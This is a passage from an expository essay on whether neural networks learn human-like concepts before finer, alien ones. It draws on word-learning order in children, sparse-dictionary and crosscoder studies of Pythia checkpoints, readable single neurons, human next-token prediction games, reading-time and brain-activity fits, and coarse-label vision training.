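| Children | baby, ball, daddy, dog, woof, yum | above, country, if, which, would |

Word frequency explained 91–94% of the variation in when the models learned words, but about 1% of the variation in when the children did. Children learn "if" late even though it is more common than 90% of the words they hear. "Yum" is among the first words they learn but among the last the models learn.

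Some differences between children and the models remain after allowing for word frequency. Children learn words for concrete things earlier than words for abstract ones, but concreteness had no detectable effect on when any of the models learned a word. English-speaking children tend to learn nouns before verbs and adjectives, whereas the two models that read from left to right learned nouns later than both. Children and most of the models tended to learn a word later if it usually occurs in long sentences.

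Books and encyclopaedias rarely use "yum", so some of the contrast comes from the texts. The measures also differ, because parents report when a child says a word and surprisal tracks when a model expects it. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) applies several definitions of learning to the same model. "Truck" is among the first ten words learned under one definition and the last ten under another.

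The comparison shows that text statistics alone don't reproduce children's preference for concrete things, which presumably comes from seeing and handling them. These results would count heavily against "human concepts first" if it meant that models learn first what people learn first. But Wentworth's hypothesis is about minds in the same environment, and a child who can chase a dog learns in a very different environment from a network trained on text.

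### Features at successive checkpoints

Surprisal can fall for many reasons, so other researchers study the models' internal activity. A sparse autoencoder, or sparse dictionary, is a second, simpler network that represents this activity as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. A crosscoder does this for several checkpoints at once, using one shared list, so researchers can see when each feature appears, strengthens or fades.

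Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Their crosscoder approximates the model's activity at checkpoint $\theta$ by

$$\hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = b^{\theta} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\theta},$$

where $x$ is a token in its context and $b^\theta$ is a constant. The number $f_i(x)$, which measures how active feature $i$ is, comes from the shared list. The vector $d_i^{\theta}$, the feature's contribution to the activity, has its own value at every checkpoint. Training penalises long vectors, so a feature that is of no use at some checkpoint ends up with a vector there of almost zero length. The length therefore shows when the model acquired the feature.

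Ge and colleagues found few features before about step 1,000 apart from those produced by the random starting weights. The loss still fell quickly in this period, towards the lowest value that a table of token pairs could reach. Most lasting features began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token formed at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. For example, they help it predict "Lovelace" after "Ada" if the full name has already appeared. Features that depend on the wider context formed over the same period, which is consistent with models learning long-range structure slowly.

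Pythia's training steps are much larger than those in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Each step uses about 2 million tokens, so by step 1,000 a Pythia model has trained on about 2 billion tokens, roughly 60 times as many as their models had at the same step.

Ge and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 features. More complex features tended to reach full strength later (correlation 0.31), but complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. *sparse features through time* reports the same tendency in Pythia-70M. Most features in the larger model fit none of the three types that Ge and colleagues could define by rule, so the order in which those types emerged describes only a minority of the model's features.

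Subject-verb agreement illustrates how features build on one another. To choose "are" in "The teachers near the desk are", a model has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" appeared later, and several of these were the most important one for the task at different points in training.

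*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) followed the same skill in three models of about a billion parameters, using checkpoints chosen because accuracy or internal activity changed sharply there. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on sentences of this kind rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, by which point the model had completed 1.4% of its training.

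For each feature, Bayazit and colleagues calculated how much of its effect on the task came at each checkpoint. Some of the features that mattered after 1 billion tokens responded to spelling, such as one for the ending "-ists", as in "elitists", and one for the letters "man", in both "the man" and "manned aircraft". By 4 billion tokens there was a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Features for prepositions and for nouns made from verbs, such as "performance", had most of their effect only at the end of training, after 286 billion tokens.

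A feature that groups a man with a manned aircraft cuts across human categories. On this evidence, a network starts with pieces of spelling rather than with human concepts that it then refines, and some of its later features match grammatical categories. That agrees with the rising part of Olah's curve, although the order is not strict, since a feature for the noun "woman" also mattered after a billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues picked the ten features at each checkpoint with the largest effect on tests written by linguists, so one would expect those features to match grammatical categories well.

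### Early features that last

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate dictionary at each of seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched features that were active on the same tokens. New features appeared about 40 times faster in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. Features with widely spread activity lasted longest. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features with the most widely spread activity at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of those with the narrowest.

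About 50 of the features identified in each model persisted through most of the checkpoints. In the smaller model, 73% of these already existed at step 1,000, when the loss was still above 5 nats (it ended at about 2.9). Removing all the persistent features from the finished model raised its loss by 0.90 nats, while removing a similar number of narrow features made no measurable difference. The contrast was weaker in the larger model, where removing the persistent features raised the loss by 0.52 nats and removing the narrow ones raised it by 0.24.

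Part of this follows from the definition. A feature had to be stable at four or more of six checkpoints (steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000), so one that first appeared after step 40,000 could not qualify. Stecher and colleagues also ignored features active on fewer than one token in 200. Most human concepts are rarer than that, and most finer structure presumably is too.

The early features that persisted were not especially meaningful either. Some marked how a discourse is organised, but others tracked boundaries between bytes, the units in which computers store characters. The byte features contributed more to the rise in loss than those with a recognisable meaning.

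By step 1,000, these features already responded to mostly the same things as in the finished model, but their effect on the model's predictions was not yet settled. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the features' output directions in the finished smaller model with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as if they had removed the features. A model can therefore have a feature long before that feature is of much use for prediction. If the same is true of rarer features, the step at which a concept appears in a model may be a poor guide to when it starts to reduce the loss.

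### Detail that comes from the dictionary

A larger dictionary often divides one feature into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. The narrower features may reflect finer distinctions in the network, but splitting can also happen when the network makes no such distinctions.

Suppose a model represents the time of year as a position on a circle, and a dictionary may use only one feature at a time to describe that position. With $n$ evenly spaced features, the average share of the squared length that the dictionary misses is

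$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

Four features miss 18%, twelve miss 2.3% and fifty-two miss 0.12%. A small dictionary would therefore have features for the seasons, a larger one for the months, and a still larger one for the weeks, even though the model is the same in each case and has only a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) studies such continuous shapes.

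Splitting seems to be less of a problem in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders. The researchers saw it only rarely, among very active features, and the parts had slightly different patterns of activity. Another difficulty is that dictionaries with different random starting points learn partly different features, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes in its study of how a model's output layer develops.

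In 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that how often a concept occurs predicted whether a dictionary of a given size had a feature for it. A dictionary is itself a small network that gradient descent trains to reduce an average error. As in the model, features that are useful often reduce that error more, so a dictionary with limited room will favour common features regardless of what the model has learned. The finding therefore doesn't show the order in which the model learned the concepts.

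If a model represented 10,000 concepts equally well, a dictionary with room for 1,000 features would capture roughly the 1,000 most common, and one with room for 4,000 would also capture the next 3,000. Rare concepts would seem to emerge in order of frequency as the dictionary grew, even though the model had all of them from the start.

Crosscoders have a further bias towards early training. Ge and colleagues took 20 of their 32 checkpoints from the first 10,000 steps, about 7% of the run, to see early changes in detail. A feature that emerged at step 100,000 would be present in only about four checkpoints. Describing it would do little to reduce the total error, so the crosscoder is less likely to learn it than a feature that lasts from step 1,000. This sampling may partly explain the apparent shortage of late features.

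Researchers can estimate when a model acquires a named concept without relying on the dictionary. For example, they can collect examples of sarcasm and train a probe to detect it at every checkpoint. They cannot do this for a regularity that nobody has noticed, because they have no way to collect examples of it. Probes can therefore correct the dates for human-scale abstractions, but the dates for finer structure remain as uncertain as before, which makes a fair comparison between the two very difficult.

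### Looking for what people can describe

More generally, critics of these methods worry that researchers who judge features by whether people can describe them will find features that people can describe.

In Ge and colleagues' work, Claude read the ten passages in which a feature was most active, summarised the feature in fewer than 20 words and rated its complexity from 1, for a single word, to 5, for varied contexts with an interesting theme. This scale doesn't suit a feature whose theme no language model could state. Such a feature might get a low score because it looks like a jumble, or a high one because the model invented a theme.

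Judging a feature by its strongest responses can also make it seem more specific than it is. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" but that might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to seemingly unrelated text. Some of Levinson's labels for belief-like shapes in Gemma also failed on new passages.

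A model has not necessarily learned a feature just because we can describe it. Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M already existed at step 0, before training began. A network with random weights still gives each token its own pattern of activity, so a dictionary can contain a feature for the word "dog" before the network has learned anything about dogs. Stecher and colleagues found that about a third of the features that would last were already weakly active at the start.

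*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean the part of a model's activity that dictionaries fail to reconstruct. Olah has also raised the possibility that much of what networks contain is "effectively unobservable dark matter", in a remark quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

Running the model on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of its real activity gives one measure of this remainder. When Bayazit and colleagues did this, the loss mostly rose by less than 0.2 nats, a small part of the total. However, the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues put all of Chinchilla's reducible loss at 0.157 nats. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and the increase may often have been well below 0.2 nats. But it does mean that a reconstruction good enough for most purposes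 could still be missing as much predictive information as Chinchilla would need to reach the lowest loss predicted by the fit.

This missing information may not be finer latent structure. Some of it may be rare human concepts that the dictionary was too small to include. Some may be continuous quantities, like the time of year, that a short list of features describes badly. A dictionary is also designed to use only a few features at once, so it would do poorly on anything that a model spreads over hundreds of them, whether or not people would recognize it.

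### Reading single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers may need dictionaries less, because most individual neurons are readable. Researchers had turned to dictionaries largely because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata helped establish that view but now thinks researchers misread the evidence.

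The best-known example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked again and saw that it detects V shapes. In extracts that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes more than a hundred other neurons in the same network, apparently unnoticed before, that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

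Cammarata then audited a language model, Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls the audit preliminary.

Cammarata's idea of recursive generalization also describes an order of learning, in which a neuron detects one pattern and then related ones as it develops. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Like the features in Bayazit and colleagues' models, this neuron went from spelling to meaning. But a single case can't show how common this is.

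GPT-2 XL shows how much the unexplained share of a model depends on who is interpreting it. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points. The model had not changed. Better tools account for some of the difference, and a more generous standard for "one meaning" may account for some too. thezvi warns against comparing the old 1.7% with the new 90%, which comes from a different model and a different method.

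IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still look like mixtures. This objection is hard to dismiss, because with enough ingenuity a person can find something in common between almost any two pictures. The V-shape reading did pass a stricter check by predicting responses to new examples, which is much better evidence than fitting the old ones. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and it responds in the opposite direction to rounded shapes.

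Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from November 2026, offers some independent support. It reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. However, a neuron that contributes only one concept at a time could still contribute one that no person has.

Most of the neurons in Cammarata's results could be described, but a readable neuron need not match a concept that people already use. The V-shape neuron groups cats with cars, which no dictionary or encyclopaedia would do, yet its meaning is obvious to anyone told what to look for. A neuron in a language model responds to a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for this, and perhaps nobody had thought of it as a category, but every part of it is familiar. Another neuron responds to "pr" and to web addresses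 in Base64, a computer encoding that people can't read. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words.

So a high share of readable neurons suggests that people can understand much of what lies outside the human vocabulary, as they could with some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts. It doesn't show that a network has stayed with human-scale abstractions. Cammarata also finds that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If that holds up, the fall in interpretability that Olah's curve predicts has not yet appeared in single neurons, even though the distinctions are getting finer.

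These percentages count neurons, and a neuron's main function may account for only part of its effect on predictions. Auditors can classify a neuron as readable while setting aside its minor secondary patterns and weak responses, which could easily contain a slight but useful regularity. The unexplained 2–4% could also matter out of proportion to their number, as the byte features did in Pythia.

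Nanda's other doubt is about combinations of neurons. A neuron for pointed objects might play a different role when it is active alongside a neuron for socks, much as two random bits can together predict a third that neither predicts alone. A model with millions of readable neurons could therefore represent a distinction that no person has made, and a list of what each neuron does individually would not include it.

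## Comparing models with people as prediction improves

If Chris Olah's curve is right, a network's concepts should match ours best when it performs at about human level, and match less well as it improves further. Language models passed human level at next-token prediction some years ago. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described two games that tested this in the blog post *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*. The paper *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) later revised some of the figures.

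In the first game, 60 players guessed the most likely next token in random passages of web text. The website revealed the right token after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time (the post had put it at 49%), and GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven players who made over 500 guesses each, which takes about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

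Some of the gap arises because the players hadn't studied how the tokenizer splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. But this filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do, so it is unclear how much of the gap was due to unfamiliar tokens.

The second game estimated the players' perplexity. People can't give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the players compared two at a time. Suppose the right word is "bone", and a reader thinks "nose" is three times as likely, "toy" is equally likely and nothing else is possible. Relative to "bone", the three words have likelihoods of 1, 3 and 1, which add up to 5, so the reader's probability for "bone" is one fifth. The 54 players compared the right token with alternatives drawn from the language model GPT-2 small. Their estimated perplexity was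 worse than the language models' and above the range of 7 to 60 that Shannon's bounds imply.

This estimate deserves less weight than the first game's result, because players could choose only among 11 answers between 1% and 99%. Suppose a player is certain of the right word. Nine of ten words drawn from GPT-2 small are that word, and the tenth is one to which the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand. Because the player can't answer more than 99%, the method estimates the player's probability for the right word at about 50%. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand. Drawing only a few alternatives per passage biases the estimate in the players' favour, but by an unknown amount.

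### Does better prediction require alien concepts?

A Redwood commenter on the post relates the result to Olah's curve. A model that predicts text at human level might contain mainly the crisp abstractions that people use for the task. But even small models are well past that level, so the commenter concludes that they "probably contain alien abstractions".

The scores alone don't support this conclusion. As the post says, much of next-token prediction is guessing sentence structure and word choice. Suppose a writer uses "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40% of the time. A predictor that knows these frequencies has an average loss of 0.97 bits on the choice. A reader who knows both words but gives "big" a probability of 90% has an average loss of 1.42 bits. The predictor's loss is almost half a bit lower, even though it has no concept that the reader lacks.

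Another commenter suggests that people could be much better than GPT-3 at grasping what a writer means or what mood the writer is in, but much worse at guessing the exact words. Perplexity would mostly measure the second ability. The winning network, GPT-Neo-125M, is small, which supports this view. It is close in size to Pythia-160M, in which researchers have found features for plural nouns, the ends of phrases and boundaries between bytes. Nobody has identified every feature in such a network, but beating people at this game doesn't seem to require exotic concepts.

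Other commenters object that the games' scores understate people's ability to predict text. Go players train for years before anyone compares them with a machine, while these players had a few hours at most. One commenter argues that the brain predicts language constantly and may do so very well, but that a novice can't turn those predictions into guesses on a website. If so, models passed human level later than it appears from the games. A better test would measure people's expectations without asking people to report them.

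### Reading times

People read expected words faster than unexpected ones. Researchers measure this by tracking readers' eyes, or by having them press a key to reveal each word. They then fit a regression of the form

$$t_i = a + b\,s_i + (\text{other predictors of reading time}) + \text{error},$$

where $t_i$ is the reading time for word $i$ and $s_i$ is its surprisal under a language model. The other predictors include such things as the length of the word. The model's fit is the improvement in the regression when surprisal is added.

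For years, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. In 2020, *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* reported that three language models still gave upcoming words too little probability compared with how often people guessed them, especially nouns, verbs and other content words. From about 2022, however, studies of larger models found that better prediction went with a worse fit to reading times. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that surprisal from larger models fits reading times worse, and that for most models of current size the fit is best after about two billion tokens of training. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) show that within a single set of models, the fit rises to a peak and then falls as prediction improves, both for stories that people read with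 key presses and for newspaper editorials that they read with eye tracking.

Most of the decline involves rare words. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) compared four families of models on four collections of reading times. Larger models did worst relative to smaller ones on the least frequent words, because they predicted those words too accurately. We would expect this if networks learn common things first and use additional capacity for rarer ones.

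One worry was that the models had seen the test passages during training. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) searched two training datasets for five sets of reading materials and found relatively little overlap. They also found the same negative relationship between model size and fit.

The fit between a model's surprisal and human reading times can peak very early in training. Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, trained networks of 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child meets by the age of ten. The fit to the reading times of 179 people peaked at around iteration 250 of 2,000. Judging by their longer runs, that is roughly 140 million tokens, or about one and a half passes through the text. One network started with random wiring that handicapped its learning. Its loss stayed high, and it continued to predict reading times surprisingly well.

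The training schedule may partly explain when this peak occurred. Kotar and Tuckute increased the size of the updates over the first 250 iterations and then began to reduce it, so the peak coincides with the end of this warm-up. The schedule could also help explain why the peak came after so much less text than the two billion tokens in the earlier work.

Even two billion tokens is early in a network's acquisition of human concepts. A Pythia model reaches that point at about step 1,000, when most of the lasting features that Ge and colleagues found were only beginning to form. Reading-time fit peaks when a network's expectations are about as weak as a reader's, regardless of which concepts produce them. If the fit measured how closely a network's concepts match ours, it should have kept rising as features for grammatical categories developed.

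### Why larger models predict too well

Oh and Linzen attribute the difference between models and people to memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. A model can also memorise some passages after a few exposures, and it forgets them less easily than people do.

Their example is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo." Readers who don't know the fact might give "Tupelo" a probability of one in a thousand. If each bit of surprisal adds 4 milliseconds to their reading time, they slow down by about 40 milliseconds. A model that has learned the fact might give the word a probability of 90%, and a regression on the model's surprisal would predict a delay of less than 1 millisecond. The model has learned one more fact than the readers, but it has the same concepts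 of a singer, a city and a birthplace.

If the model had instead predicted "Tupelo" from a nameless pattern in the rhythm of the previous sentences, its surprisal and the regression's error would be the same. A decline in fit can therefore come from either better recall of human knowledge or finer latent structure, and its size doesn't show which.

Oh and Linzen describe an analysis in which models, especially large ones, gave proper names much lower surprisal than human reading times would suggest. Factual recall should help most with names. In another example, 41 people and Llama 3 continued a sentence about an astronomer, and the model gave high probabilities to astronomers' names, including the correct one, Carrington. His name is obscure, but it is still part of human knowledge. The evidence from reading times is correlational, as Oh and Linzen acknowledge, and an analysis of names can't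 rule out that finer structure helps with other words.

Models differ from people more clearly where short-term memory limits people. In "The keys on the table is rusty", people often overlook the error because "table" interferes with "keys". Models make this kind of mistake much less often. People also struggle to find the subject of "ate" in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and the models' surprisal does not predict how much people slow down there. In both cases, models differ from people by applying the ordinary grammatical concept of a subject more reliably.

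Repetition has a similar effect. When a passage appears a second time, models assign probabilities close to 1 to its words. People can't predict the words nearly as accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage exactly. In Pythia, the induction features that help a model copy earlier text mostly form after step 10,000, well after the model's predictions best fit human reading times. This timing is consistent with the memory explanation, although many other features form in the same period.

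Researchers can also weaken a model's memory and see whether the fit recovers. Limiting a model to a few recent words, or making it give those words more weight, improved the fit in several studies, though at least one had a conflicting result. Training on less text also improves the fit, but either explanation predicts this, because the network learns fewer unnamed regularities as well as fewer facts. Restricting access to earlier words is more informative because it leaves the model's stored knowledge unchanged, but it would also hide any finer structure that spans long distances.

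### Brain activity

Another way to compare models with people is to record brain activity while people read or listen. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 34 checkpoints of each. They used five datasets of activity in the brain's language network, a group of regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words. They used the same contrast to select language units in each model, then compared those units with the brain's language regions.

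AlKhamissi and colleagues then trained a regression to predict brain activity from the activity of these units, and tested it on stories or topics left out of the training data. When sentences from one passage could appear in both the training and the test data, the scores of trained models were about twice as high. They then divided each correlation by a ceiling based on how well other people's brain activity predicts a new person's.

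Untrained models already reached about half the score of trained ones. They have no concepts, but they combine information from several words, and AlKhamissi and colleagues found that this was the main source of the similarity. The score stayed near this level for the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply, and peaked at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training. It then stayed roughly level. The score followed a very similar course in large and small models.

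The rise in the brain score followed the models' knowledge of grammar more closely than their world knowledge or reasoning, which kept improving after the score levelled off. Up to about 2 billion tokens, the brain score also rose as next-word prediction and the fit to reading times improved. These relationships later faded, and in larger models the brain score and the reading-time fit moved in opposite directions.

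The brain scores plateau rather than fall, although the paper's subtitle, which describes models as outgrowing the human language network, could suggest that they become less like it. One would also expect a plateau if a model learned more facts and reasoned better, since people do most of their reasoning outside the language network. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) makes this distinction between linguistic and other abilities. It also notes that models learn when a line of text will break, which isn't part of human linguistic competence, though a typesetter would understand the pattern immediately.

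A plateau can't rule out finer latent structure either, because the regression can give little or no weight to units that don't help predict the brain. If a model kept its feature for plural nouns and added a thousand features that no person has, the score could stay the same. If the model divided plural nouns into ten unnamed subclasses, the regression could recover the original category by adding them together. The score would have to fall only if the model lost the human distinction or made it hard to extract. The plateau is therefore some evidence that alien concepts don't replace human ones, at least for grammar and up to 300 billion tokens of training, but almost no evidence that they don't accumulate alongside them.

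### Larger models and brain scores

Earlier studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) tested 25 models with 77 million to 33 billion parameters on three datasets. How well a model predicted brain activity was correlated with its size (0.95) and with its score on a test of world knowledge (0.81). Neither was correlated with how well the model predicted reading times. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* reports that predictions of brain activity in three people improved steadily, by about 15% in total, as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters.

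Part of the disagreement probably comes from the regression. It uses several hundred numbers per word from the smallest models and several thousand from the largest, so it has more to choose from when the model is larger. Testing on new sentences prevents it from succeeding by pure memorisation but doesn't remove this advantage. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units from every model, size no longer reliably predicted the score. Lin reports in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* that larger models do worse once the number of dimensions is controlled.

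Surprisal avoids this problem because it is a single number per word, however large the model. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2026) used it to compare 17 models on two sets of brain scans. The models that were better at predicting text fitted the scans worse, as they do reading times, so the decline isn't specific to eye movements or key presses. The brain-scan result is ambiguous in the same way, since a brain that doesn't expect "Tupelo" will respond with surprise, whatever led the model to expect the word.

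The results are compatible if a larger model's internal activity still contains what the brain represents, but its final predictions also draw on much other information. Its surprisal would then become less humanlike even though its human concepts remained intact. This is plausible, but the results that control for dimensionality do not settle whether some of the human structure also becomes harder to extract.

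### Coarse and fine labels in vision

Experiments with images can vary how fine a network's distinctions are while keeping everything else fixed. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks to sort the same photographs into different numbers of classes. The standard task has 1,000 classes, and the coarse versions had between 2 and 64.

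The coarse classes came from a network that had already learned to represent images. The photographs were split in half along the direction in which the network's activity varied most, then split again along the direction of next-greatest variation, and so on. Three splits give eight classes, each with over a hundred thousand very different pictures. New networks then learned these classes from scratch.

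Mehta and Bonner compared their networks with brain scans from eight people, recordings from two macaques, and 4.7 million judgments in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. For each system, they listed how different every pair of pictures was and checked whether the lists agreed. Networks trained on as few as eight classes were at least as similar to the brain's higher visual areas as those trained on 1,000. The eight-class network matched the human judgments better than the 1,000-class network did for 82% of the objects. It also beat every established model they tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, which were trained on far more images.

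The choice of classes mattered. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixels, which mostly reflect properties such as brightness, were less similar to the brain than an untrained network. Mehta and Bonner also defined eight classes by hand, based on whether a thing is natural or artificial, small or large, and indoors or outdoors. These worked nearly as well as the automatic classes. Human similarity judgments therefore seem to depend heavily on a few broad distinctions that people can easily name.

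The coarse networks' accuracy at sorting photographs into their own classes poorly predicted how closely they resembled the brain. A network can improve at its task without becoming more human-like, as happens in the later stages of next-word prediction.

The 1,000 classes are human categories too, and many are breeds of dog. A network can therefore move away from ordinary human judgments by learning distinctions that other people, such as breeders, make. If a network represents only whether a picture shows an animal, the squared distance is 0 between two terriers of different breeds and 1 between a terrier and a lorry. Adding an equally strong feature for each class increases the squared distance between pictures from different classes by 2, so these distances become 2 and 3. The network still separates animals from lorries, but the difference stands out less, and its judgments look less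 like those of someone who sees two dogs and a lorry.

This comparison treats every feature alike, whereas the regressions in the language studies can ignore irrelevant ones. When Mehta and Bonner used regression on the brain scans, eight-class networks still matched 1,000-class ones. However, keeping only the main dimensions of a 1,000-class network did not turn it into an eight-class network, so training on finer classes had reorganised the representation as well as adding detail.

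The results show what training on coarse classes is enough to produce, but they don't show that a network trained on fine classes, or on text, learns the coarse ones first. Each network had a fixed set of classes throughout training, and the automatic classes came from networks that had already learned much finer distinctions.

### Testing for concepts that readers lack

Comparing a model with people who know the facts it can recall would separate recall from finer structure more directly. If readers who have recently learned where Presley was born read "Tupelo" as quickly as the model's surprisal predicts, recall explains the gap for that word. Oh and Linzen cite a result that points this way, in which some training on biology or physics textbooks made models better at predicting how specialists in those subjects read, although too much made them worse again. Specialists have concepts that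 average readers lack, so some of the model behavior that looks inhuman compared with average readers may be expertise.

Pooling many readers' guesses isn't enough to show what people can predict. In an earlier experiment that Shlegeris and colleagues describe, the combined guesses of 50 people on a podcast transcript were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. If the correct word is "Tupelo" and 49 people guess "Memphis" while one guesses "Tupelo", a vote discards the only evidence that a person could know the answer. Researchers would have to look for the best-informed reader on each word and account for the chance that, among many readers, someone will be right by luck.

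Researchers could start with words that a larger model predicts clearly better than a smaller one, and give human readers whatever help they need to predict the same words, including reference books, the earlier pages and time to study them. If the larger model still predicts better than the readers across many similar words, its advantage might come from finer structure. It might also come from better calibration, such as a more accurate estimate of how often writers choose "big" over "large", so the readers would also need the relevant word frequencies. The researchers would then have to find what inside the model produces the advantage and test whether anyone can learn to recognise it, as grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's concepts.

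Reading times and brain scans can't do this last part. A reading time is one number for a word, and two readers can slow down equally for different reasons. Each point in a brain scan combines the activity of a very large number of neurons over several seconds, so it usually wouldn't show features as narrow as those in a language model. Scores that use agreement between people as their ceiling also compare a model with what those people have in common. A concept that only a lacemaker has would count as noise in the brain data, and as a departure from human reading if a model had it.
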